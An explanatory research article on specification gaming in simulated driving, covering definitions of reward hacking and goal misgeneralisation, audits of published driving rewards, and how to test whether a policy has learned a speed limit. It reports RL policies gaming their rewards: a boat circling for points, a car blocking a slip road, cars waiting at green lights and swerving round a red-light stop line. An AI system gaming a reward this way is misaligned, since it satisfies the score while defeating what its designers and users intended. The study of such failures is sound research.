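# Specification gaming in simulated driving, and how to test whether a policy has learned a speed limit

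## What does it mean for a driving policy to game its reward?

Researchers use reinforcement learning to train computer programs to drive simulated cars by trial and error. The program acts and receives a score, and a training algorithm adjusts it so that actions that led to higher scores become more likely. The score only approximates what the person who designed it wanted, so a program can sometimes raise it by driving in a way nobody wanted. Researchers call this specification gaming, or reward hacking.

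### One car on one road

Several times a second, a driving simulator produces a description of the scene: the simulated car's speed, the edges of the road, the vehicles nearby and the next point on the route. A neural network turns that description into steering, acceleration and braking. The rule the network has learned is the policy. After each step the simulator also produces a number, the reward, and the sum of the rewards over a drive is the return. Most training algorithms discount the sum so that later rewards count slightly less. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) uses a discount factor of 0.999 per 0.3-second step, so a reward at the end of a 20-second drive is worth about 94 per cent of one at the start.

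Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, describe a whole training run of this kind on a map of Tartu, Estonia. Each drive lasts 20, 30 or 40 seconds, and every tenth of a second the policy picks one of 13 steering angles and one of 7 accelerations. The car receives 0.25 points for each waypoint it reaches and a small reward for moving along its lane. It loses points for hitting another vehicle or the road edge, for crossing the stop line at a red light, and for accelerating, braking or cornering too hard. At the highest collision weight, a crash at 10 metres per second subtracts 2 points, equal to the reward for eight waypoints.

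At the start, the policy acts roughly at random. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, compares the outcome of each stretch of driving with a continually updated forecast of the return, and makes the actions that beat the forecast slightly more likely. The cars then drive again with the updated policy. One of the two networks that Sisask and colleagues built trained on 630 years' worth of driving in eight to ten days on a single graphics processor. Safety affects training only through the reward. After training, the policy normally receives no reward and only turns observations into steering and acceleration.

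All of this takes place in closed-loop simulation, in which the car's actions change what happens next. If the policy steers a little wide, the next description shows the car a little wide of its lane, and the policy has to drive on from there. An easier test is to show the policy a frame from a recorded human drive, ask for a plan, and score the plan without carrying it out. The policy then never has to deal with the results of its mistakes. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this kind of test can miss. On NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores four-second plans made from recorded frames, the plans of four leading driving models succeeded on 86 to 95 per cent of turns. When the same models had to drive simulated cars through turns, they passed between 9 and 68 per cent, depending on the model and the simulator, even though the rule for passing was more lenient.

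*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.90 between NAVSIM scores, which are based on recordings, and scores on a closed-loop benchmark. It suggests that the rest of the gap comes from small deviations that compound over minutes of driving. For speeding, closed-loop testing matters more than that correlation suggests, because a speeding car benefits by getting further along the road sooner, and a recording doesn't show the car arriving early. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, adds that scoring against recordings typically leaves out feedback from broken rules.

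### Gaming, and two failures that resemble it

Roughly, designers want a driving policy to get people where they are going safely, lawfully and without dawdling. This is the intended objective, and nobody has a formula for it. The reward uses waypoints, crashes and stop lines as measurable substitutes, which makes it a proxy reward. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define gaming as behaviour that satisfies the letter of an objective without bringing about the outcome its designers intended. They attribute gaming to the description of the task, since the learning algorithm is working as it should. A better algorithm may make gaming worse, because it can find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would have missed.

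OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case, an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which awards points for hitting targets along the course but not for finishing it. The agent circled in a lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire and crashed into other boats, but scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

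Rewarding a boat for hitting targets along a course is a reasonable way to encourage it to follow the course, as long as the targets don't reappear. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI Finds A Way* that one has to judge a reward together with its environment. They sort reward hacking into cases where the reward itself is flawed and cases where the reward is sensible but the environment has a gap, though they admit the boundary is fuzzy. In one example from driving, Sisask and colleagues found a policy that used the oncoming lane to get around the stop line at a red light.

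A policy that games its reward drives badly but earns a high return. A policy that has not yet learned to drive also drives badly, but its return is low. The failed turns that Gao and colleagues studied look like the second case. Most often the car left the road or ran into something beside it. In one set of failed turns, correcting the heading of each plan, typically by less than two degrees, rescued about half. No score rewards clipping a wall, so these failures reflect a lack of skill rather than a loophole. The distinction matters for speed limits because an incompetent policy can look obedient simply by stalling, as one of the models, Alpamayo 1.5, did on 30 per cent of the turns in one simulator.

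Goal misgeneralisation is harder to tell apart from gaming. The reward is sound and the policy earns it honestly in training, but the policy learns the wrong thing. In the standard demonstration, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on a video game called CoinRun. The only reward was for reaching a coin, which in training always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. "Reach the coin" and "go right" had earned exactly the same return in training, so the reward favoured neither.

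Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, turned this into a two-part definition. In the new situation, the policy must still be capable of what its designers intended, but its behaviour must fit some other goal. The first part excludes incompetence, so they do not count an agent that got stuck when they flipped its view upside down.

For a driving example, suppose a policy is trained on a map where every road has a limit of 50 km/h, with a reward that correctly penalises any speed above the posted limit. "Stay under the posted limit" and "stay under 50" then earn the same return on every drive. On a 30 km/h street, the two rules allow different speeds. A tester who saw the policy drive at 50 there might suspect an error in the reward, but wouldn't find one.

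More varied training helps, and sometimes a little variety is enough. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the problem. But *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that if the situations that separate the true goal from its stand-in are rare enough in training, a policy that pursues the stand-in is close to optimal by the usual measure of average return. How rare they must be depends on the task.

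The order of training matters too. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to seek objects in mazes, most of them in two stages with a different target in each. They then offered every agent 276 pairs of objects to choose between. In about 90 per cent of held-out cases, a simple ranking of the objects predicted which of two an agent would pick more often, and a preference for features of the first-stage target persisted through the second stage. These are toy mazes, but if driving policies behave similarly, a habit of driving fast that forms early in training could outlast a later stage that penalises it.

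### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. They suppose that alongside the proxy there is a true reward, one that captures the intended objective completely. Write J(π) for the return that policy π earns on average. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

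J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π), while J_true(π′) < J_true(π).

In words, some change of policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true one.

Suppose a drive lasts 36 seconds on a road with a 50 km/h limit, and the proxy reward is one point per 100 metres covered. A car at 50 km/h covers 500 metres and a car at 70 km/h covers 700. Suppose the designers also value each 100 metres at one point, but would give up four points to avoid a drive spent above the limit.

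| Policy | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Drives at 50 km/h | 5 | 5 |
| Drives at 70 km/h | 7 | 3 |

Moving from the upper row to the lower one raises the proxy return by two points and lowers the true return by two, so the proxy is hackable. This depends on the size of the speeding penalty that the proxy omits. If speeding lowered the true return by only one point, the true returns would be 5 and 6, and this pair of policies would not show that the proxy is hackable.

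Skalse and colleagues make the same point with a robot that cleans three rooms of equal value. If the robot earns reward only for the attic, the proxy is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic (proxy 1, true 1) above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen (proxy 0, true 2). If the robot earns reward for the attic and the bedroom, the proxy still omits the kitchen, but it never ranks one set of rooms above another that has a higher true reward. So an incomplete reward can be safe, provided that the total value of what it omits is no more than the value of the least valuable thing it includes.

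That result holds for a robot that either cleans a room or does not. Skalse and colleagues prove that when policies can choose actions with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if either reward gives every policy the same return. This is because a policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. If the proxy's weights are not aligned with the true weights, some small shift in those frequencies will raise one sum and lower the other.

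This makes the definition very strict, and arguably too strict, according to Skalse and colleagues. Nearly every reward anyone could write for driving is hackable in this sense, though Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the condition clearly too restrictive and argues that a definition needs a threshold for the true reward. Its replacement, as restated in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), starts from a reference policy under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true return than the reference policy.

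This definition is closer to what people mean when they complain about a reward, but whether a policy counts as hacking now depends on the reference policy. If driving at 70 km/h maximizes the proxy reward and earns a true return of 3, it counts as hacking when compared with a careful driver whose true return is 5, but as an improvement when compared with a timid driver whose true return is 2. The older definition is good enough for studying whether a car keeps to a speed limit. Under that definition, we look for a change in behaviour that gains reward and loses what the designers wanted, and we need experiments to find out whether training produces it.

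### The speed limit as a test case

A speed limit suits such experiments partly because it is easy to measure. Comparing the car's speed with the posted limit at each step shows whether the car is breaking it. Few traffic rules are as easy to check. Sisask and colleagues, for example, report that they have not yet found a general algorithm for deciding whether a vehicle yielded at a stop line.

A speed limit also conflicts with progress. In the Tartu simulator, a car driving at the limit takes five seconds on average to get from one waypoint to the next, so in 20 seconds it reaches about four waypoints and earns 1 point. A car going a quarter faster reaches about five and earns 1.25. Sisask and colleagues list no reward term for speeding. A limit is binding when an agent could earn more by breaking it. A limit of 50 km/h is not binding behind a lorry travelling at 30 km/h, so obeying it there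 is not evidence that the agent has learned the limit.

Designers can write the speed limit into a simulation in different ways. A penalty subtracts from the reward whenever the car is too fast. A cost is a signal kept separate from the reward, for instance a 1 for every step above the limit and a 0 for every other step. A cost only records violations unless designers add a constraint, which requires the cost to stay below a stated bound even if that reduces the reward. Designers can also build the limit into the physics, so that the car cannot exceed it. Rowe and colleagues cap the car's speed in the vehicle dynamics and also subtract up to 1 point from the reward for each step above a limit.

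If the simulator's physics caps the car's speed, the car can't break the limit, but this doesn't show whether the policy has learned it, because the policy may have been accelerating against the cap for the whole drive. A penalty lets the car speed but reduces its reward for doing so. In the 36-second drive above, a 3-point penalty for speeding reduces the fast car's reward from 7 to 4, below the lawful car's 5, so training favours the lawful car. If the reward for distance is doubled and the penalty stays the same, the lawful car earns 10 and the fast car earns 11 (14 minus 3), so training favours speeding.

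A policy already trained under the old reward does not repeat this calculation when it meets a road where speeding would gain more. It acts on whatever it learned in training. It may have learned the limit, meaning that it keeps to the posted limit, without retraining, when the limit, the road or the gain from speeding changes. Or it may have learned a habit that happened to match the limit on the training roads. A tester therefore needs to find out whether the policy obeys the limit and, if it does, whether it has learned the limit or obeys only because obeying earned more on the roads and under the reward used in training.

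## What do the reward functions written for driving actually prefer?

A reward function is a formula, so anyone can check it for faults without training a policy, by comparing the returns (total rewards) it would give to two imagined drives. It "prefers" the drive with the higher return only in the sense that training pushes a policy towards that drive. If almost everyone would choose the other drive, the reward function is faulty.

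In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) based eight checks on this idea and applied them to 19 publications from 2017 to 2020 about reinforcement learning for driving. They studied ten closely. Only one of the ten described its training problem thoroughly, so Knox and colleagues asked the other authors for the missing details.

| Check | Sign of trouble | A failure is |
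|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward gives points for a way of driving, not only for results | a fault |
| Preference ordering | The reward ranks two drives the opposite way from nearly everyone | a fault |
| Indifference point | The reward accepts far more risk than people do | a fault |
| Learnable loophole | Trained policies share a bad habit that raises their return | a fault |
| Missing attribute | Something people care about has no effect on the reward | a warning |
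| Redundant attributes | Two terms measure the same outcome | a warning |
| Trial-and-error design | The designers adjusted the reward until the trained agent drove well | a warning |
| Incomplete description | The publication omits reward terms, the discount, the time step or what ends a drive | a warning |

### Points for a way of driving

The most important result of a drive is whether the car arrived, which is known only at the end, and a policy early in training almost never gets that far. Designers therefore add points for behaviour they think will help, which is called reward shaping. Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 publications did this, and thought two more arguably did. Some rewards gave points for overtaking or keeping far from other vehicles. Others took points off for leaving the lane centre, changing lanes or turning the steering wheel.

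Each of these is a rule of thumb with obvious exceptions. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages the car from moving away from an erratic driver. Shaping can also make learning faster while lowering the best performance the policy can reach, and a designer watching the training run may notice only the faster learning.

Points that accumulate over time cause a further problem. If a car earns a small bonus for every step it spends in the centre of its lane, a slow car spends more steps there and earns more. Ng, Harada and Russell published a remedy in 1999. The designer gives every state s a score Φ(s), such as a higher score nearer the lane centre, and the bonus for moving from state s to state s′ is

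F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. The car now earns points for approaching the centre and loses them again for leaving it. If Φ is zero at the end of every drive, the discounted bonuses add up to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. Every drive from the same start therefore gets the same total bonus, and the bonus cannot change which policy is best. This guarantee is called policy invariance.

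Eight of the ten closely studied papers used shaping. None of the eight separated the shaping from the reward for results or discussed policy invariance. One of them, a 2018 paper on a racing game, acknowledged that its cars missed the best racing line because the reward kept them in the middle of the track.

### A crash or a parked car

In their preference check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. They presume that any stakeholder would prefer the parked car. The comparison was possible for nine of the ten reward functions, and seven of those nine gave the crash a higher return.

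The reward published in 2017 with CARLA, a widely used open-source driving simulator, gives 1 point per metre of progress and 0.05 points for each km/h of speed gained. It takes off 2 points if the car ends up entirely in the wrong lane, and 0.00002 points if a collision wrecks the car. On a one-kilometre route, a car that reaches 60 km/h and crashes halfway earns 500 + 3 − 2, or about 501 points, while a parked car earns 0.

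Suppose a simpler reward gives 100 points for a completed trip, 0 for staying parked, and 50 minus a collision penalty for a crash halfway. With a penalty of 20, the crash scores 30, which is more than staying parked. The penalty has to be above 50 for staying parked to score higher than the crash.

The right order is not enough, because the reward may still accept a great deal of risk. With a penalty of 100, a crash earns −50. A policy that completes its trip with probability p, and otherwise crashes halfway, then earns on average

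100p − 50(1 − p),

which is zero when p is one third. This is the indifference point. The reward favours driving over staying parked as soon as the car completes more than one trip in three. Knox and colleagues convert the indifference point into a distance:

km per collision = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × route length.

On a 10 km route this gives (0.5 + 0.5) × 10 = 10 km per collision. Counting trips gives the same answer. In three trips, the car completes one and crashes 5 km into the other two, so it covers 20 km and has two collisions.

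In this example the car earns 10 points per kilometre, so a 100-point penalty cancels the reward for 10 km of driving. To require 2,000 km between collisions, the designer would need a penalty of 20,000 points, 200 times the reward for a completed trip.

Knox and colleagues calculated this distance for the two published rewards that ranked the parked car above the crash. The indifference point was one collision per 0.11 km for a reward for crossing junctions with poor visibility, and one per 1.02 km for a reward for driving through crowds. For comparison, they used American crash statistics to roughly estimate the crash rate of drunk drivers aged 16 and 17. Even under the stricter reward, a policy could crash about 2,000 times as often as those drivers and still score as well as a parked car. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than that of the drunk teenagers.

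The comparison is crude. One of the nine rewards was for the racing game, the human figures count only collisions reported to the police, and Knox and colleagues had to assume many of the speeds and route lengths. The junction route is about 20 metres long, so a kilometre of driving on it includes about 50 junctions, far more than a kilometre of ordinary driving. But these problems are unlikely to account for a factor of 2,000.

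### Would a realistic penalty teach the car to stay parked?

Designers have a reason to keep collision penalties small. Early in training, a policy crashes on nearly every drive. If the penalty for a crash is much larger than the reward for progress, the quickest way to raise the return is to stop moving, and a policy that keeps the car still never gets the experience it needs to drive better.

*DriveMind* (2025) describes a policy trained with PPO on a reward of −1 for a collision and 0 for everything else, which ended up driving at speeds close to zero. This is an extreme case because the reward gave nothing for driving, so staying parked was the best possible policy. The worry about large penalties is that a policy will stay parked even when good driving would earn more.

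Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen and suggest that designers either begin with a policy that already drives reasonably well or start with a small collision penalty and raise it to its proper value as the policy improves. They argue that the small penalty should be temporary, because a penalty low enough to keep an untrained policy moving will be too low for a competent one. Once the penalty reaches its proper value, the best policy is the same as if it had started there. Training may not find that policy, however, because early preferences can persist, as they did in Brown and Young's mazes.

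*CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) keeps the collision penalty small throughout. Its reward is the percentage of the route completed, up to 100 points. A collision ends the drive and subtracts only 1 point, so that a policy early in training doesn't score lower by driving than by staying parked. A crash halfway therefore earns about 49 points and a parked car earns 0, so the reward fails the preference check.

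Nevertheless, the trained policy hit other vehicles about a seventh as often as Roach, an earlier reinforcement learning planner, on the same CARLA benchmark. Thirty times as much training probably explains part of the difference. A crash halfway also forfeits the other 50 points, so a safe drive scores higher whenever the policy is capable of one. A reward can therefore fail this check without producing a policy that crashes often. The failure matters most when the car has to choose between taking a serious risk and not driving at all. In that situation, the CaRL reward favours the risk however likely a crash is.

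### Why tuning hides the faults

You can check a reward function for a loophole by taking a drive that contains some bad behaviour, changing as little as possible to remove it, and comparing the returns. If the bad version has the higher return, the reward probably has a loophole. Jaeger and colleagues, for instance, traced a habit of waiting at green lights to points that the Roach reward gives for standing still at red lights.

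Knox and colleagues found no catastrophic loopholes in the driving literature, but they did not conclude that the rewards were sound. Eight groups of authors described how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. They wrote a weighted sum of terms, trained a policy, watched it drive, changed the weights or the terms, and repeated this until they were satisfied with the driving. The designers would have noticed and closed any spectacular loophole along the way.

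This procedure removes the bad behaviour that the designer sees. It does little to check how the reward ranks other drives, and success on the test roads makes the reward look better than it is. For example, if a designer raises a speeding penalty until the cars stop speeding, the penalty may still be too small for an emptier road, where speeding gains more. Knox and colleagues also suspect that designers usually train the final policy for longer than the trial versions, which gives it more time to find a loophole.

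Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Inverse Reward Design* that a reward that works in the scenarios its designers thought to check may fail in others. They proposed treating the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants rather than as a complete statement of it. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) instead searches for environments that expose a reward's faults while the designer can still correct them. In one of these, a nearly empty road with two other cars, the simulated car crashed, which a designer who tested only on busy roads would have missed.

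*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) was the first direct study of designing rewards by trial and error. It used a small grid game in which an agent must eat as often as it can, but can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Food and water are in different corners. The researchers trained agents with 5,196 reward functions and ranked the functions by how well the agents played. When they changed only the discount factor, from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking was almost unrelated to the old one (a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 means identical). A reward function tuned for one training set-up may therefore be a poor choice for another.

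Booth and colleagues also asked 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly doctoral students, to design a reward for the game. Of these, 97 per cent added shaping, although the algorithms could learn without it. The best policy under the submitted reward was also the best way to play in 25 of the 30 cases when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but in only 14 when they were in opposite corners. Someone who tested only the easier layout would have approved 11 rewards that failed in the harder one.

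The main cause was that participants scored each situation by how good it was, forgetting that the agent collects the score again at every step. One participant gave 0.3 points per step for being hungry but not thirsty. The best policy under that reward was to stand at the water and drink until the game ended.

Flat speeding penalties can go wrong in the same way, because once a car is speeding, driving faster reduces its total penalty over a given distance. Suppose a car loses 1 point for each second it spends above a 50 km/h limit. A kilometre at 70 km/h takes 51 seconds and loses it 51 points, while a kilometre at 100 km/h takes 36 seconds and loses it 36.

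### Automated trial and error

Language models now do much of this work. In *Orchestrate, Generate, Reflect* (2025), a model that handles both images and text proposes the terms of a driving reward and a range of values for each, such as 80 to 100 points for reaching the destination. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) reimplements 14 published methods in which a model writes reward code, trains policies with it and revises it based on the results. Its tasks are in robotics rather than driving.

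One of these methods, CARD, includes a version of the preference check. Before training on a new reward, it tests whether the reward ranks successful attempts from earlier rounds above failed ones. This can catch a gross error with little computation, but only among the kinds of behaviour that earlier policies produced. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) scores how closely a reward's ranking of behaviour matches a person's, though the score is only as reliable as the preferences the person states.

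Automation has not removed the underlying problem. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports that two of its researchers watched the nine highest-scoring policies on a set of humanoid robot tasks and judged the movement of all nine unnatural. The benchmark's own reward was partly at fault, since a robot they had scripted to hop along facing backwards scored about as well.

### Is speeding among the usual terms?

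Driving rewards very often include a term for speed, but mostly to encourage it. *A Survey of Deep RL and IL for Autonomous Driving Policy Learning* (2021) found that collisions were the most common safety term and speed the most common efficiency term. Eight of the ten rewards that Knox and colleagues describe in detail include a term for speed, but only one of those descriptions mentions keeping under a speed limit. Another reward gives the most points at 18 km/h, whatever the road.

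A newer count comes from *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025), which covers about 100 papers that use CARLA. Its table of reward terms lists 72 works with a collision term and 59 with "speed control" (usually points for staying near a target speed). It also lists 38 that penalise drifting from the lane centre or planned path, so this kind of shaping is still common. Only 13 works appear under "speed penalty", a label that also covers penalties for standing still, so at most about one paper in eight has a separate penalty for driving too fast.

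A car also loses points for speeding if the reward uses the posted limit as its target speed. If the target is a fixed number, the reward contains no information about the limit. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the broader criticism that driving rewards tend to ignore the context in which the car is driving.

The gap persists in two papers from 2026. The reward in *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* gives points for distance and for speed as a fraction of 80 km/h, but has no term for a posted limit. On a road with a 50 km/h limit, a car driving at 70 earns more per step than a car driving at 50 but takes fewer steps, so over the same route the two earn equal totals for distance and speed. Discounting then favours the faster car, because its points arrive sooner. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* has a speed-limit term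 in its reward formula but switches it off in both fixed rewards it uses as baselines, including the one it calls complex.

CaRL penalises speeding by multiplying the car's reward for progress by a factor below 1 while the car is above the limit. Without discounting, a lawful drive over the whole route earns 100 points and a speeding drive earns less, so the reward passes a preference check for speeding.

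Training, however, discounts each later step by a factor of 0.99, so a reward 500 steps away counts for less than 1 per cent of its value. On a long route, the discounted return then depends mainly on how quickly the car collects points. A car driving at 70 km/h on a 50 km/h road makes progress 1.4 times as fast as one driving at the limit. Speeding therefore raises the discounted return unless the penalty factor for speeding is below about 0.71, even though it lowers the undiscounted total.

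## What have trained driving policies done to earn reward in unintended ways?

Researchers have found driving models blocking a slip road, waiting at green lights, swerving around a stop line and standing still in traffic, each time because the behaviour raised a score. But a fault visible in a reward function on paper may never show up in the driving, as with CaRL's small collision penalty.

### Blocking the slip road

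In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) simulated cars joining a motorway from a slip road. Most of the cars followed a standard formula that imitates human drivers by going as fast as possible and slowing down when the car ahead gets too close. A policy trained with PPO controlled the acceleration of the others, which had to merge. The true reward favoured short journeys and gentle acceleration. The proxy reward replaced journey time with the average speed of the traffic, which seems nearly equivalent.

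Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the motorway traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped the joining car on the slip road, so it never arrived. This can earn more reward because the reward is average speed. Suppose there are 20 cars on the motorway and one on the slip road. If the car merges and everyone slows from 30 to 28 metres per second, the average speed is 28. If it stops and the motorway traffic carries on at 30, the average is 20 × 30 / 21, or about 28.6.

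Pan and colleagues could see this because they had written both rewards. They trained networks of many sizes on the proxy and plotted both returns against size. At a certain size, the proxy return jumped, the true return dropped, and the simulated drives showed the stationary car. They call such a sudden change a phase transition. Testing only the smaller networks would have given little warning of it.

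They sort such errors into three kinds. A misweighted reward includes the right things in the wrong proportions. An ontological error measures something else in place of the intended quantity, such as speed in place of journey time. An error of scope measures the right quantity over too small an area or too short a time. Four of their proxies concerned traffic:

| Proxy reward for traffic | Kind of error | Low true return? | Sudden drop? |
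|---|---|---|---|
| Penalises acceleration too little | misweighting | no | no |
| Penalises lane changes too little | misweighting | yes | yes |
| Uses average speed in place of journey time | ontological | yes | yes |
| Measures speed only near the merge | scope | yes | yes |

The paper also tests five more proxies on a simulated pandemic, blood sugar control in a diabetic patient, and an Atari game. Five of the nine proxies overall led to policies with a low true return, and in four of those five cases the true return dropped suddenly.

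The same labels apply to speed limits. A speeding penalty that is too small is a misweighting, and one that applies only near speed cameras is an error of scope.

### Waiting at a green light

The Roach reward for the CARLA simulator gives points at every step for how closely the car's speed, position and heading match values calculated by hand-written rules. At a red light the target speed is zero, so a stationary car earns full points for speed. Traffic lights in CARLA have long red phases and short green ones. Jaeger and colleagues found that some policies therefore stayed still when the light turned green, losing a few points until it turned red and they could collect full points again. Waiting also carries no risk of a crash, which is an advantage for a policy that can't yet drive.

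The researchers noticed this in drives from a policy trained for about two million steps, which was stationary in front of a green light. In many training runs, the behaviour later faded but did not disappear entirely. One fully trained policy slowed from 4 to 3 metres per second as it approached a green light, then accelerated to 5 once it was past, presumably because going slowly gave it a better chance of catching the next red.

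Their replacement reward, the one used in CaRL, is

r = RC × ∏p − T.

RC is the percentage of the route that the car completes during the step, and ∏p is the product of the penalty factors, each between 0 and 1, for faults such as speeding or drifting out of the lane. T is the one-point deduction for a collision or for running a red light.

Under this formula a waiting car earns nothing, because RC is zero, and no behaviour can collect points indefinitely, because the total is limited to 100. Discounting also discourages waiting. At ten steps per second and a discount factor of 0.99, a ten-second wait cuts the present value of all later rewards to about 37 per cent of what it would otherwise be.

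The factor for speeding is also strict enough to cancel the advantage that discounting gives a faster car. It falls linearly from 1 at the limit to 0 at 8 km/h above it, and stays at 0 beyond that. On a 50 km/h road, a car at 54 km/h covers 8 per cent more ground per second than a car at the limit but keeps only half of its points. For any limit above 8 km/h, even slight speeding lowers the reward per second.

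A finite reward can still lead to unsafe driving once the car finishes its route. Jaeger and colleagues also trained CaRL on nuPlan, a simulator built from recorded traffic, where every drive lasts 15 seconds even if the car finishes early. After finishing, the car had no more points to lose, and the policies drove aggressively and took less care to avoid collisions. In response, the researchers made 60 of the 100 points a bonus for surviving the full 15 seconds. This partly returns to rewarding time instead of progress, since a parked car that nobody hits would now collect 60 points, though driving the route safely still earns more.

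In another experiment, they added separate points for keeping to the speed limit, driving comfortably and avoiding collisions, to match how nuPlan calculates its score. This raised the nuPlan score by about 2.5 points. In preliminary tests on CARLA, it made the driving worse, because a car that doesn't move gets full marks for all three. Any reward that gives points for keeping to the limit, instead of deducting them for speeding, has this flaw. On nuPlan, a policy can't avoid driving altogether, because the car starts each drive at the speed of the recorded human driver.

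### What happened when training got bigger

Jaeger and colleagues then compared the two rewards at different mini-batch sizes, where the mini-batch size is the number of simulated steps the training algorithm averages over each time it adjusts the network. The table gives driving scores on a CARLA benchmark, averaged over five training runs. The score is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for each infraction.

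| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 | 2 |
| CaRL | 21 | 38 |

The fall from 34 to 2 happened because the policy didn't drive on many routes, not because it used the green-light trick more often. Staying still earned it high rewards for position and heading but a low one for speed. By the end of training it had begun to accelerate but hadn't yet learned to steer. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that averaging over more steps smooths out the random variation that would otherwise move a policy away from mediocre behavior.

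CaRL's simpler reward made it possible to increase the mini-batch to 16,384 and train on 300 million steps, which brought the score to 64. The same set-up scored 31 with a mini-batch of 1,024 and 10 million steps. CaRL outperforms Roach partly because its reward closely resembles the benchmark's score, since both count route completion and lower the total for infractions. A hand-written planner that receives extra information about each test scenario still did better, with a score of 73.

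Some of these policies' unwanted behavior came from their input rather than the reward. The input included a line marking the planned route lane by lane, and policies followed it even when the reward allowed other lanes. They changed lanes wherever the line did, sometimes into other cars. Jaeger and colleagues removed the line outside junctions and gave the policy a wider view. The rate of collisions with vehicles fell from 1.41 to 0.91, but the policy took more wrong turns. Like the CoinRun agent that ran to the right instead of seeking the coin, the policy had relied on something that worked in training but that the reward didn't require.

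### Around the stop line

Sisask and colleagues trained their policies by self-play, in which copies of one policy drive all the moving cars. Their simulator represents a traffic light as a coloured line across the lane that enters the junction, and a car loses points if it touches the line while it is red. In the tests, this penalty was 1 point, as much as the reward for four waypoints. The line doesn't extend across the oncoming lane, and some cars swerved into that lane to pass the light, which avoided both the penalty and the wait.

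The researchers looked for an explanation because their results on CARLA were poor. On one set of test routes, the better of their two policies had a red-light violation rate of 2.20, compared with 0.01 for Gigaflow, the larger self-play system they were trying to reproduce. They inspected 110 violations by hand and found that only about 16 per cent were detours through the oncoming lane.

The other 84 per cent came from a difference between the training rules and CARLA's. In training, a car that had already crossed the stop line when the light changed did not commit a violation. CARLA counts a violation if the car isn't fully inside the junction when the light turns red. Using the violation rate to measure gaming would therefore have overstated it about sixfold. For the real cases, Sisask and colleagues propose an extra penalty for driving through a junction while the light is red, whichever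 lane the car uses.

Stop signs were different because the reward did not cover them. The map of Tartu doesn't distinguish stop signs from give-way signs, which are much more common there, so the designers chose not to penalise crossing either kind of line. They watched 117 stop-sign violations on CARLA. In 62 per cent, the car had no other vehicle to deal with. In 24 per cent, it stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign. In the remaining 14 per cent, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. I would not call this gaming, since the reward left the rule out and the policy mostly did what its designers had asked for.

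Sisask and colleagues also built test scenes on the Tartu map to find out which traffic rules the policy had learned without a specific reward. The policy did best at choosing lanes. In 128 scenes where a car started in the wrong lane for its turn, it turned from the wrong lane only once, although it often changed lanes just one to three seconds before a left turn.

The car handled pedestrians less well. When a pedestrian was waiting at a crossing, the car stopped in 39 per cent of 64 scenes. When the pedestrian was already walking across, the car stopped in 14 per cent, drove behind them in 71 per cent and cut in front of them in 15 per cent.

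The gap between safe and lawful driving was clearest when one car had to give way to another. In 63 scenes, two cars approached a junction or roundabout on course to collide, one on the main road and one behind a stop line on a side road. They never collided, but in 59 per cent of the scenes the car on the main road gave way even though it had priority. When the researchers hid the stop lines from the policy and reran the scenes, the outcome changed in only one of the 63. The cars had learned to avoid each other, and there was no sign that they used the stop line to decide which went first.

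This pattern makes sense because a policy earns more reward by avoiding a crash, regardless of who legally has priority. A speed limit on an empty road is more like the stop line, because a car that ignores it loses no reward unless the reward function includes the limit.

### Simulated drivers that stall

The last case comes from software that generates traffic for testing self-driving cars. Lu, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents*, trained a model on recorded traffic to continue each vehicle's movement for eight seconds. A user can steer the simulated drivers by turning up one of four scores: safety, staying on the road, speed or acceleration. The model learns from the recordings, without reinforcement learning, which movements go with a high or low score, and then generates movements to match the requested score.

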